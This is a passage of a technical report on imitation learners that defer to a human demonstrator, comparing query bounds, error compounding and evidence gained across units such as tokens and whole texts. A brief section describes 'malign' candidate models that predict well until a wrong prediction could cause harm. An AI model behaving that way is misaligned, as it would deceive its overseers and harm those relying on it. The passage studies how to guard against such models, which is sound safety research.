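Theorem 1 rests on a result about prediction, Theorem 6(i), which has no such factor. For each action, take the gap between the demonstrator's true probability and the lowest probability that any kept model gives. Theorem 6(i) limits the sum of the squared gaps to (24/w + 12)/α³, however many actions there are. But θ is the plain sum of the gaps, and to get from one to the other the proof uses the inequality

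(sum of gaps)² ≤ |A| × (sum of squared gaps).

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every action has the same gap. In the licence price example, the only gap is the 0.4 between the representative's true probability of quoting 45 dollars and the lowest estimate of it, so the square of the sum and the sum of the squares are both 0.16. The inequality allows for an extra factor of 50,000, but this example doesn't need one.

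If two models disagree slightly about every token, their disagreement about whole texts will be spread over an astronomical number of texts. The gap for each text is tiny, so the squares of the gaps are nearly zero even when the gaps add up to a large total. Simply deleting |A| from the theorem would therefore be wrong.

A variant of the same proof removes it. The argument below is a direct calculation that does not appear in the paper. It uses the distance between two models summed over all actions, instead of handling each action separately.

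1. The paper's Lemmas 8 and 9 limit how far the weighted average of the top n models can be from the demonstrator over all time. Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into total distance without counting actions, turns them into a limit of 16/w on the sum of squared distances.
2. A kept model makes up at least a share α of such an average, and there are at most 1/α kept models. Their squared distances from the demonstrator therefore add up to at most 64/(wα³).
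3. θ is at most the sum of the kept models' distances. Squaring a sum of 1/α terms costs one more factor of 1/α.

The result is E[Σ θ³] ≤ 64/(wα⁴). The limit on queries now depends on the unit only through the number of timesteps, so it is lowest for the whole text, 63 times as high for the token and 400 times as high for the bit. This limit is no more practical than the first, since it allows 4 × 10¹⁴ × N^(2/3) queries for N whole texts when α is one in a billion and w is one in a million. A designer should not choose a unit by comparing such limits, because changing the proof is enough to reverse the ranking.

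### An argument about the worst case

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some dependence on 1/w is unavoidable, in a comment on michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the AI Alignment Forum post that announced an early version of the work. Suppose the imitator has N equally plausible models of the demonstrator and faces N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. At one decision, all the wrong models predict the same disastrous action. At each of the others, one wrong model rules out the right action and the rest predict it. The imitator doesn't know which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask at all N. The correct model's prior weight w is 1/N, so the number of queries grows as 1/w. For models a trillion bits long, 1/w could be far more questions than a human could answer.

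Cohen agreed that no better count was possible and said his own bound was worse, but he thought the example was unrealistic. He expected a typical observation to rule out at least half of the wrong models that started with more weight than the right one. As long as that continues, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano accepted that this would hold for a while, but pointed out that the theorem does not cover it.

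Christiano's count also depends on the unit. Each answer eliminates so few models because it covers only one decision. If the N decisions were N tokens in one text, an imitator that deferred the whole text would ask only once, though the demonstrator would still write N tokens.

In the same thread, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that requires fewer questions. It assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same situation. The designer needs an upper limit, ε, on the total prior weight of malign models, which predict well until a wrong prediction could do harm, and a lower limit, δ, on the prior weight of the correct model. The imitator discards models with a prior weight below δ at the start. At each timestep, it adds up the weights of the surviving models that predict each action. It takes an action without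 asking if that action's total leads by more than ε or if the other action has no weight left, and otherwise it asks the demonstrator.

The imitator asks only when the two sides are nearly balanced, so at first each answer removes about half of the surviving weight. After roughly log(1/ε) queries, about ε of the weight is left. After that, each answer removes at least one model, and each model weighs at least δ, so at most about ε/δ more queries are possible. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, the total is about 1,000 queries, compared with a million if the count grew as 1/δ. The total does not depend on the number of timesteps, so an imitator could in principle apply the rule one bit at a time to any amount of text.

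Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for deterministic humans. For humans whose choices vary, he expected the number of questions to grow as ε²/δ². He also thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make both versions unusable.

### Counting episodes

These results are all measured in queries, regardless of what each query contains. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether interaction helps imitation learning, depending on whether they count whole episodes or single states.

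Foster and colleagues count episodes when they compare online learning with behaviour cloning, which fits a policy offline to finished demonstrations. A learner's shortfall is the demonstrator's average score per episode minus the learner's. If scores run from 0 to R and the demonstrator is deterministic, behaviour cloning on n episodes leaves a shortfall of at most about R × log B / n, where B is the number of policies the learner can represent.

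They then constructed a task on which no method, online or offline, can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times H/n. It has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and each timestep is worth up to one point, so R can be as large as H. Cloning already achieves this rate, so interaction cannot beat it in general, even when a single mistake loses at most one point. A similar lower bound holds when the demonstrator's choices vary.

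Interaction can still help, for example when the learner has a separate policy for each timestep, with nothing shared between them. The online guarantee then replaces R with the loss from a single mistake, which may be much smaller. But Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical systems share parameters across timesteps. A language model does too, since it uses the same network for every token.

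In the task behind their lower bound, the state never changes during an episode, so labelling a whole episode reveals no more than labelling one state, as Li and Zhang (2024) observe in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. The demonstrator gives the same answer H times. If the count is in episodes, the H − 1 redundant answers don't add to it, so a method that avoided them would get no credit.

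### One question per episode

Li and Zhang count labelled states. They assume that the demonstrator is deterministic and that one of the learner's B candidate policies matches her exactly. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a variant of a standard online method called DAgger. In each round it takes four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode.
2. Pick one of the visited states at random.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in that state.
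4. Shift weight towards the policies that gave her answer a high probability.

After N rounds, the learner picks one of the N policies it has used, at random, and follows it for a whole episode. Leaving out constants and a term for the desired confidence, the shortfall is at most

μ × H × log B / N for STAGGER, and
R × H × log B / (C × N) for cloning on the same budget.

Here μ is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. C is the price of one interactive label, measured in ordinary demonstrated states, and is at least 1. The money for N interactive labels would buy C × N demonstrated states, or C × N / H complete demonstrations, which gives the second formula.

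Dividing one formula by the other cancels the horizon. STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is much smaller than R/μ, that is, if interactive labels are fairly cheap and mistakes are easy to recover from. In the 100-token email, R is 100 if each correct token scores one point. If the representative loses only one point in recovering from a wrong word, R/μ is 100. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 labels, STAGGER's guaranteed shortfall is about 0.14 points. Cloning's is 14 points if C is 1, 1.4 if C is 10, and 0.14 if C is 100. But if a wrong price can lose the client, and with it all 100 points, R/μ is 1 and STAGGER has no advantage at any value of C.

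These comparisons, like those for bits and tokens, are between upper limits. Li and Zhang's case is stronger because they tested it, but they leave open how few labels suffice in general.

The experiments used four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant", in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Trained neural networks served as demonstrators, and episodes lasted 1,000 timesteps. When interactive labels and demonstrated states cost the same, STAGGER learned faster and more steadily than cloning. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels. Its advantage was larger on the harder tasks and small for the ant and a one-legged hopper. For the walker, the results suggest that interaction would be worthwhile even if an interactive label cost three times as much as a demonstrated state. The theory does not strictly cover these tests, because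 it assumes discrete actions and the simulated bodies' actions are continuous.

In a further experiment, the learner could request a total of 400 labels for the ant and the hopper, and 1,200 for each of the other two tasks. If it had been able to request labels only for whole episodes, it could not have had even one episode labelled on the first two tasks, and only one on each of the others.

### Why labelling whole episodes wastes answers

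If the demonstrator labels all H states in an episode before the learner updates its policy, every label corrects the same old policy. When the learner misuses a phrase ten times in one email, she has to correct it ten times, although an update after the first correction would have prevented the other nine mistakes.

In online learning theory, labelling whole episodes is a case of delayed feedback. The learner makes up to H choices before it gets feedback on the first, and in the worst case its total error grows in proportion to the delay. According to Li and Zhang, whole-episode labelling therefore needs H times as many labelled states for the same guarantee. For 100-token emails, that is 100 times as many. A version of their algorithm that labels whole episodes performs only as well as behaviour cloning.

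The loss comes from collecting many human answers before learning from any of them, whichever unit the learner acts in. A system could hand over whole paragraphs and still learn from the first sentence of the human's answer before it drafts the next paragraph.

Like other online methods, STAGGER asks only after the learner has acted. An early version of the policy could send real clients many wrong prices while asking about only one token per email. An imitator that defers has to ask before it acts, at every point where it is unsure, so it can't limit itself to one question per episode. STAGGER's counts show how little labelling an imitator needs to learn, but it would need more to be safe while learning.

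### Demonstrations first, questions afterwards

A learner can also combine the two units. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, begins with complete demonstrations and discards every policy that contradicts any of them. It then runs STAGGER on the remaining policies. Its guarantee is close to the better of the two separate guarantees, apart from a logarithmic term that may grow with the horizon in the worst case.

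They also describe a task where combining demonstrations and questions works far better than using either alone. A driver follows a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal. The road sometimes leads onto a safe slope, from which the expert returns to the edge. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, and a learner that does not know how to leave stays there for the rest of the episode. The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations never show the way out. A learner that starts with questions alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the road. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and then needs only a few questions, mostly about the rest area.

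In a task with S states and episodes of H timesteps, behaviour cloning can still perform badly after a number of episodes proportional to S, and STAGGER can still perform badly after a number of labels proportional to H × S. WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with roughly S/H episodes and a constant number of questions. In a simulation with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and episodes of 100 timesteps, cloning still did poorly after its demonstrations had covered 80 per cent of the slope. WARM-STAGGER, starting with 800 demonstrated states, did much better than either method alone.

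The task was designed to favour the combination, but the MuJoCo results also support it. When an interactive label cost twice as much as a demonstrated state, WARM-STAGGER with a suitable share of demonstrations outperformed both of the simpler methods. For the sales imitator, complete old emails show what the representative normally writes with little effort from her. Questions about single choices are worth the extra effort in situations that her own emails never reach, such as after the imitator makes a mistake she would not make.

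### Choosing which states to ask about

STAGGER picks its states at random. In *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) had already proposed choosing them based on earlier answers and the learner's experience in a simulator. They reduced the problem to ordinary active learning, in which a learner picks which examples to have labelled, and found the method highly effective in four test domains.

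Choosing which orders to ask about reduces the number of questions, as in a binary search. Suppose the representative gives a discount on orders above some number of seats, and the imitator wants to find that number. Reading her emails at random narrows it down slowly, because most orders are far from the threshold. If the imitator instead asks about an order halfway between the largest that got no discount and the smallest that got one, each answer halves the range.

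*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) extended the work. Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier method by Syed and Schapire, which learns from complete episodes, needs on the order of H³/ε labels before the learner can act for a whole episode with an error rate below ε, where H is the horizon. Active querying needs on the order of H × log(H³/ε). With a horizon of 100 and ε at 1 per cent, and leaving out constants, the earlier method needs 100 million labels and active querying needs about 1,800, equivalent to labelling about 18 complete episodes.

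Part of the difference arises because the older analysis is looser than that of Foster and colleagues. The active method also assumes that the demonstrator is close to deterministic, that the learner's set of policies contains the demonstrator's policy, and that this set is not too rich. It also needs a simulator to generate the states it asks about. Simulated clients might be enough for questions about discounts, but they would not raise the unexpected requests that an imitator most needs help with.

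Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, drop the requirement of a deterministic demonstrator. Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, decides at every timestep whether to ask and, like STAGGER, asks only after acting. It compares its margin, the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, with the most that any model consistent with past answers could differ from its current one. It queries if a difference that large could change which action is most likely.

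Leaving out constants and some logarithmic terms, and with a finite set of models for each timestep, the number of queries is at most about

H × Σ (ties + d × log M / ε²), summed over the H timesteps.

M is the number of models for that timestep. "Ties" is the number of episodes in which a noise-free version of the demonstrator would reach a near tie at that timestep, meaning that her two most likely actions are less than ε apart. The eluder dimension, d, is the length of the longest series of situations in which each could still reveal something the earlier ones did not. The bound on the shortfall is the same except that it lacks the factor d. If there are no near ties, the number of queries barely grows with the number of episodes.

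For M models, d can be as large as M − 1, as in Christiano's worst case, where each answer eliminates only one model. Sekhari and colleagues proved that, for single decisions, some dependence of this kind is unavoidable for any method that keeps its errors low. In practice, on a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, their method performed as well as others that query at every timestep, with far fewer queries.

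Sekhari and colleagues also proved that a learner restricted to finished episodes from a noisy demonstrator may need a number of episodes that grows as 2^H. This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result because the learner has a different goal in each paper. Sekhari and colleagues want it to match what the demonstrator would do if she always took her likeliest action. Someone who takes her likeliest action five times in eight will do so 100 times in a row about once in 3 × 10²⁰ episodes, so her records almost never show such a run. Foster and colleagues compare the learner with the demonstrator as she is, noise included. An imitator that should reproduce the representative's habits, including her occasional discounts, has the goal Foster and colleagues set, so the exponential growth does not apply to it.

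Near ties make RAVIOLI's bound sensitive to the unit. Suppose the representative's likeliest token always has a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1. The margin is then 0.8 at every token, and 1/ε² can be as low as about 1.6. Her likeliest 45-token paragraph has a probability of only 0.9⁴⁵, or less than 1 per cent. Its margin over the next likeliest must be smaller still, so 1/ε² is at least 13,000. Moving from 100 tokens to three paragraphs reduces H² from 10,000 to 9, but 1/ε² rises by a larger factor, so the bound increases. For free text, an imitator that asks whenever two options are nearly tied would ask about almost every paragraph, even when the only doubt is over a comma.

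## How do errors in small units add up over a long sequence?

An imitator that seldom asks for help has to be right about the choices it makes alone. Its error rate depends on what the designer counts as an error, which might be a token the demonstrator would not have chosen, a false claim, or a failed task. A low rate of one kind of error does not guarantee a low rate of another.

Suppose the sales imitator writes 1,000 emails of 100 tokens each and gets 1 per cent of the tokens wrong, or 1,000 tokens. Those errors could be spread one per email, so that every email differs from what the representative would have written, or they could fill ten emails and leave the other 990 exactly right.

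Writing "Hi" where the representative would have written "Hello" is a token error but not a false claim. Writing "40" for "45" may lead to several false claims if later sentences explain a discount that doesn't exist. If the representative is wrong about what the licence covers, an imitator that copies her perfectly will repeat her false claim without making any token errors. It will also fail at some tasks, because she doesn't win every client.

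In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured step accuracy and task accuracy separately. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Step accuracy is the share of updates that are correct given the previous total, and task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. After one early mistake, every later total may be wrong even if the model adds correctly from then on.

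### Adding up the chances

By the union bound, the chance of at least one error in an episode is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each timestep, however the errors are related. A designer who accepts an error in 5 per cent of 500-token texts can therefore allow an error rate of 0.01 per cent per token. If errors at that rate are independent, 4.9 per cent of texts will contain one, so the bound is nearly exact. If they all fall in the same few texts, the figure could be as low as 0.01 per cent.

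A common estimate of the chance of finishing L timesteps without error is (1 − ε)^L, where ε is the error rate per timestep. If ε is 1 per cent, a 100-token text has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors, and a 500-token text has a 0.7 per cent chance. Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the length that a system completes without error half the time, ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε). This length is 69 timesteps at an error rate of 1 per cent and 693 at 0.1 per cent.

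The formula (1 − ε)ᵀ for the chance of an error-free episode of T timesteps can be derived by assuming that errors are independent, that their rate ε is constant, and that the system never corrects itself. The formula doesn't require full independence. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of an error-free episode is always the product of (1 − εₜ) over all timesteps, where εₜ is the chance of an error at timestep t given none before. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses this product for irreparable mistakes. The formula fails when εₜ changes during the episode.

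Data on software agents suggest that the failure rate changes during a task, or at least appears to. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that model, the tasks an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

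*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such data can't separate a falling error rate within each task from differences between tasks. Suppose the imitator never errs on half of all emails, which are easy, and errs on 2 per cent of tokens in the other half. The average rate starts at 1 per cent. By the 100th token, most of the hard emails already contain an error, so the rate among the emails that are still clean has dropped to about 0.2 per cent, even though no email became easier. A system that defers should ask more at the start of every email if the rate falls within each task, but more throughout the hard emails if the tasks differ. Repeated runs of the same task can show which explanation is right.

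### Adding up the distances

When the demonstrator's choices vary, it makes more sense to add up distances between policies than to count wrong tokens. KL divergence adds exactly. As Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, write it,

KL(whole text) = Σ average KL(next token | prefix),

where the average is over prefixes that the demonstrator would write. The total is the same whether the designer divides the text into tokens or paragraphs. In the example of two models that give "1" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 at every token, the divergence from the first to the second is 0.0204 per token and 2.04 over 100 tokens.

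With total variation distance, the sum of the average distances at each token is only an upper limit on the distance between whole texts. To see why, suppose the demonstrator and the imitator write side by side, and their choices match as often as their probabilities allow. At each token, if their texts have matched so far, they choose differently with a probability equal to the distance there. The whole texts differ if any choice differs, so the chance that they differ is at most the sum of those probabilities.

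The sum of the per-token distances can greatly overstate the distance between the two models over the whole sequence. In the 100-token example, the sum is 100 × 0.1 = 10, but the true distance is 0.685, and no distance can exceed 1. The sum is exact when the two models differ at only one token, as in an email where only the price is in doubt.

### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

These sums use prefixes that the demonstrator would write. Once the imitator makes a mistake, it continues from its own prefix, where it may be much less accurate.

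Cohen and colleagues recount a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator errs at a rate of ε in situations the demonstrator reaches, its total error over an episode of T timesteps can be as high as T²ε, because a single mistake may spoil every later timestep. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, relate the total to how quickly recovery is possible. With 100 timesteps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the orders of magnitude are:

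| What happens after a mistake | Total error | With T = 100, ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The next choice can put it right | Tε | 0.1 |
| Recovery takes k timesteps (here, 5) | kTε | 0.5 |
| Recovery is impossible | T²ε | 10 |

A wrong greeting in an email can leave the rest unchanged. A sentence that starts awkwardly may need several more words to repair. If an email goes out with the wrong price, the mistake may be impossible to undo, and the writer has to deal with it in every later message.

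Recovery also depends on the imitator. Spencer and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning can still suffer T²ε error even when one correct choice would be enough to recover, because the demonstrations never included the situation it is in. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve a language model's reasoning and can make it worse.

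Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely, even when each new step is no harder than the last. Most of their models were nearly perfect on the first word, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in over half its runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong. The more of those answers were wrong, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened with larger models too, but not with versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering.

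Deferral has a benefit that an error count doesn't measure. A human who supplies a doubtful token also keeps a mistake out of the prefix, so later tokens are less likely to be wrong if the imitator tends to repeat its own errors. The benefit is smaller for imitators without that tendency.

The growth can be far worse for robots. An action such as a joint angle is continuous, so the imitator is always slightly off. If a deviation of one millimetre grows by 5 per cent per timestep, it reaches 13 centimetres after 100 timesteps, but if it shrinks by 5 per cent per timestep, it almost disappears. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that damp disturbances by themselves.

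The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilize its own system but destabilize the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would not imitate either expert. Small errors grow exponentially in one of the two systems, whatever smooth, deterministic policy the learner adopts. For discrete tokens, earlier theory shows that errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon.

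A larger unit of action can help here. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a policy strayed less when it carried out actions in chunks of four or eight than when it chose each action separately. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also proposes chunks as a remedy. The benefit depends on the system settling down when left alone, and Goyal found that errors within a chunk often grew in tests of manipulation tasks.

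### A guarantee that does not depend on length

Despite all this, Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning can avoid compounding entirely. They measure the gap between imitator and demonstrator with the squared Hellinger distance, which for discrete outcomes is

D² = Σ (√P − √Q)²,

summed over all possible episodes, where P and Q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an episode. It is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies with no episode in common. Total variation is at least D²/2 and at most D, or slightly less than D by a sharper formula.

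Three pairs of models show how the measures compare. In each pair, each model gives "1" a fixed probability at every token where the two models differ. Any limit of 1 or more is uninformative.

| Models | Sum of token distances | Limit from KL | Limit from Hellinger | True total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6, at one token only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.52, at 64 tokens | 1.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
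| 0.5 and 0.6, at 100 tokens | 10 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.685 |

Foster and colleagues train the imitator with the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for language models, which adds up −log(probability) over every token the demonstrator wrote. If one of B candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 × log(B/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrated episodes. The horizon does not appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 emails and δ at 1 per cent, D² is at most 0.0037, so the total variation distance between whole emails is at most about 6 per cent. This is true for emails of 100 tokens or 1,000.

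The sum of the token losses is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so an imitator that trains on tokens is also fitting whole texts. For a deterministic demonstrator, the proof also uses the fact that the chance of the two policies disagreeing somewhere in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. We can therefore use her episodes to estimate how often the imitator will depart from her when it acts alone.

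The n in the formula counts episodes, not tokens, so it is the same for 10,000 emails of 100 tokens and 10,000 emails of 1,000 tokens, although the second set contains ten times as much text. For a fixed total of N demonstrated tokens, n is N/H and the limit becomes 2 × H × log(B/δ) / N, which grows in proportion to the horizon H. A designer who pays the representative by the word therefore gets a weaker guarantee for the same money when the emails are longer.

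Length can also affect the error through B. If the imitator has a separate policy for each timestep, log B grows with H. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not make the imitator noticeably worse. Longer sequences did make it worse when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the demonstrator's policy, which has to be more complex to keep track of more brackets.

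### When no model matches the human

The guarantee assumes that one candidate is exactly right, which is unlikely for a human demonstrator. Otherwise, an imitator can at best do nearly as well as the candidate nearest the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues find that, for an imitator trained with the logarithmic loss, the squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator can exceed the nearest candidate's by a factor that grows in proportion to H, even with unlimited data.

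Suppose one candidate writes exactly as the representative does, except to the one client in a thousand who writes in French, for whom its KL divergence from her is one unit per token. A second candidate imitates her French perfectly but quotes every client 45 dollars with probability 0.7, while she does so with probability 0.9. The first differs from her in at most 0.1 per cent of emails, and the second has a total variation distance from her of 20 per cent.

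The second candidate's fault adds 0.12 to the KL divergence per email, whatever the email's length. The first candidate's fault adds 0.001 × H, which is 0.1 for emails of 100 tokens and 0.2 for emails of 200. Training with the logarithmic loss therefore favors the first candidate for the shorter emails and the second for the longer ones, although the second is at least 200 times as far from the representative in total variation.

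Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that trains by minimizing a sum of separate losses for each token must lose a factor of order H on some task, whichever loss it uses for each token. Their example is extreme, because it has a separate policy for each timestep and a nearest candidate whose squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2^−H. A factor of 100 in squared distance is a factor of 10 in distance, so an imitator that could have been within 1 per cent of the demonstrator might end up 10 per cent away.

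The training data contain enough information to avoid this. A method called the ρ-estimator compares candidates by the probabilities they give to whole episodes, and limits how much any one episode can influence the result. In the invented case, the rare French emails could no longer outweigh all the others. The factor then stays constant however long the sequence is. But the method must search over pairs of candidates, which is impractical for large models. If a standard problem from cryptography is as hard as experts believe, no efficient algorithm can get close to a constant factor in general.

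A compromise exists for a simple class of models with two possible tokens. The algorithm learns the text in blocks of K tokens, estimating each block's distribution as a whole, and loses a factor of about ⌈H/K⌉ over a sequence of H tokens. For 100 tokens, blocks of five reduce the factor from about 100 to about 20. The data and computing time required grow faster than exponentially in K, so large blocks are impractical. The blocks are used for learning, so an imitator trained this way could still defer one token at a time.

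Xu and colleagues attribute the factor of H to how distance is measured. If KL divergence is used throughout, the logarithmic loss comes within a constant factor of the nearest candidate, but the error from limited data then grows in proportion to H, and they proved that no method can avoid this. In the invented case, the second candidate is closer in KL divergence for long emails, so choosing it is not a training error, but a designer who wants few emails to go wrong would still prefer the first.

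### Limits for an imitator that defers

Cohen and colleagues derive two more limits from the limit on expected queries. Over the first t timesteps, that limit is Q = t^(2/3) × |A|^(1/3) × K, where K depends only on α and w.

Theorem 4 concerns the whole history of t timesteps and assumes that the correct model always stays among those the imitator keeps. The KL divergence from the imitator's history to the demonstrator's is then at most

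Q / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w),

which is almost exactly Q when α is far below w. While the correct model is kept, the imitator is at most (1 + θ) times as likely as the demonstrator to take any action. Each timestep therefore adds at most ln(1 + θ) to the divergence, which is less than θ, and the sum of θ is the expected number of queries.

Theorem 5 concerns a single bad event, such as losing a client. If its probability is p when the demonstrator acts throughout, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the correct model is kept is at most

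[Q / (ln(Q³/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + Q/(3p^(1/3))))]³.

Both theorems require that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. A client who can tell when the software is writing and minds it would break this condition.

The limit in Theorem 5 falls slowly as the event becomes rarer. Even if Q were only 5, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the demonstrator could have a probability of up to 11 per cent under the imitator. For one in a billion the limit is 2.9 per cent, and for one in a trillion it is 1.1 per cent. The formula gives no useful limit unless p, the event's probability under the demonstrator, is below e^−Q. With α at one in a billion and w at one in a million, Q is about 7 × 10¹⁴ for a single 500-token text when the unit is the token. The theorem therefore shows that protection exists in principle but gives no usable figure.

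The choice of unit affects both theorems only through t²|A|, just as it affects the limit on queries. The units therefore rank in the same order here as they do for queries, and the same change to the proof reverses that order.

The inequality behind the theorems is more useful than either of them. The imitator's probability of producing any particular history is at most the demonstrator's probability multiplied by one factor of (1 + θ) for each timestep, where θ can differ between timesteps. If the values of θ add up to at most 0.5 over an email, any event in that email is at most 1.65 times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator.

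### How the bias builds up over 100 tokens

The example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 shows how these limits compare with the actual bias. The two models stay fixed, and the representative follows the 0.5 model. She makes a fresh choice at each query, so the token rule produces "1" with probability 0.55 at every token.

Strings with at least 53 ones are more likely to come from the imitator than from her. The imitator produces such a string about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 31 per cent for her, and the difference is the total variation distance of 0.38 in the earlier comparison. The KL divergence is 0.005 per token and 0.5 in total, while the reasoning behind Theorem 4 would allow a total of nearly 10.

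Under the whole-text rule, she writes 68.5 per cent of the texts, and these contain no bias. The imitator writes the other 31.5 per cent and favours strings to which both models assign high probability. Those texts are at a distance of 0.49 from hers, so the mixture's distance is 0.315 × 0.49, or about 0.15.

With 400 tokens, the distance under the token rule rises to 0.68. Under the whole-text rule, it can't exceed the share of texts that the imitator writes alone, which has fallen to about 4 per cent. The bias disappears because the human writes nearly all the texts.

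The contrast is sharper for rare texts. Under the token rule, a string of 100 ones is 1.1¹⁰⁰ (about 13,800) times as likely as it is from the representative. Under the whole-text rule, no string is more than 1.685 times as likely. The string of ones remains almost impossible under both rules. But a 10 per cent limit per token is not a 10 per cent limit overall, which matters to a designer mainly concerned about a rare and disastrous text.

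### Each decision or all of them

If each token is guaranteed to be right with probability 95 per cent, the share of 100-token texts without an error could still be anything from zero to 95 per cent. It would be 0.6 per cent if errors were independent. A guarantee for the whole episode limits the chance of an error anywhere in it. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues gives a guarantee of this kind, which holds for all timesteps at once with probability 1 − α/w.

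The difference persists even when the imitator keeps improving. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at timestep t is 0.1/√t. Over 10,000 timesteps, the average risk is only 0.2 per cent, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about two in a billion. If the risk is 0.1/t² instead, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is 84 per cent. Theorem 4 controls only the average because its bound keeps growing, though more slowly than t.

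Plaut and colleagues set the stricter goal. Their agent can ask a mentor for help, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's as the horizon grows. They proved that this is impossible in general, because in the worst case any agent that asks less and less often will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The goal becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same goal to settings where actions have lasting effects. Its agent acts alone in states close to those it has already asked about, and asks elsewhere.

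A limit on the risk for the whole episode also lets the designer divide that risk unevenly. If the limit for a 100-token email is 5 per cent, an equal split allows 0.05 per cent per token, and the imitator has to ask about a price whenever its chance of being wrong is higher than that. If the 90 routine tokens need only 0.01 per cent each, the ten that carry prices, dates and names can have 0.41 per cent each. The imitator can then ask about those ten less often, and the limit for the email is still 5 per cent.

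## What does a single human answer tell the imitator?

An imitator that defers can ask for help less often only once its models of the demonstrator agree, and the demonstrator's answers bring them into agreement. An answer is more useful if the models' predictions of it differed widely, and less useful if it isn't what the demonstrator would have done unprompted.

### Evidence per answer

When the demonstrator answers a query, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between any two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to her answer. In the earlier example, one model gives "1" a probability of 0.5 at every token and the other gives it 0.6. Each "1" she writes multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each "0" multiplies them by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. If the first model is correct, about half of her answers will lower its odds, but the other half will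 raise them by a slightly larger factor.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the average gain per answer is the KL divergence from the correct model to the other. Here that is about 0.02 nats, the unit of evidence for natural logarithms. An imitator that starts from even odds therefore needs about 226 single-token answers to reach odds of 100 to 1, or 4.6 nats. With α at 1 per cent, that is also roughly when Cohen and colleagues' imitator would drop the wrong model. Because the answers vary by chance, the odds after 226 answers still favour the wrong model about 6 per cent of the time.

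KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a 100-token text from the demonstrator provides about 2 nats of evidence, and two or three texts are enough. She writes about the same number of tokens whether the imitator defers by token or by whole text, but the imitator takes longer to collect them under the token rule. That rule makes ten queries per text here, so 226 answers take about 23 texts. The whole-text rule has her write more than two-thirds of the texts, so the imitator gets the same evidence from the first three or four.

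The comparison changes if the models disagree at only one token. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to the sales representative quoting 45 dollars and the other assigns 0.1. If she types "45", the odds shift by 9 to 1 toward the first model. The average gain is 1.76 nats, so two or three such answers bring the odds to 100 to 1. If she writes the whole email instead, the average gain is still 1.76 nats, because the models agree on the other 99 tokens.

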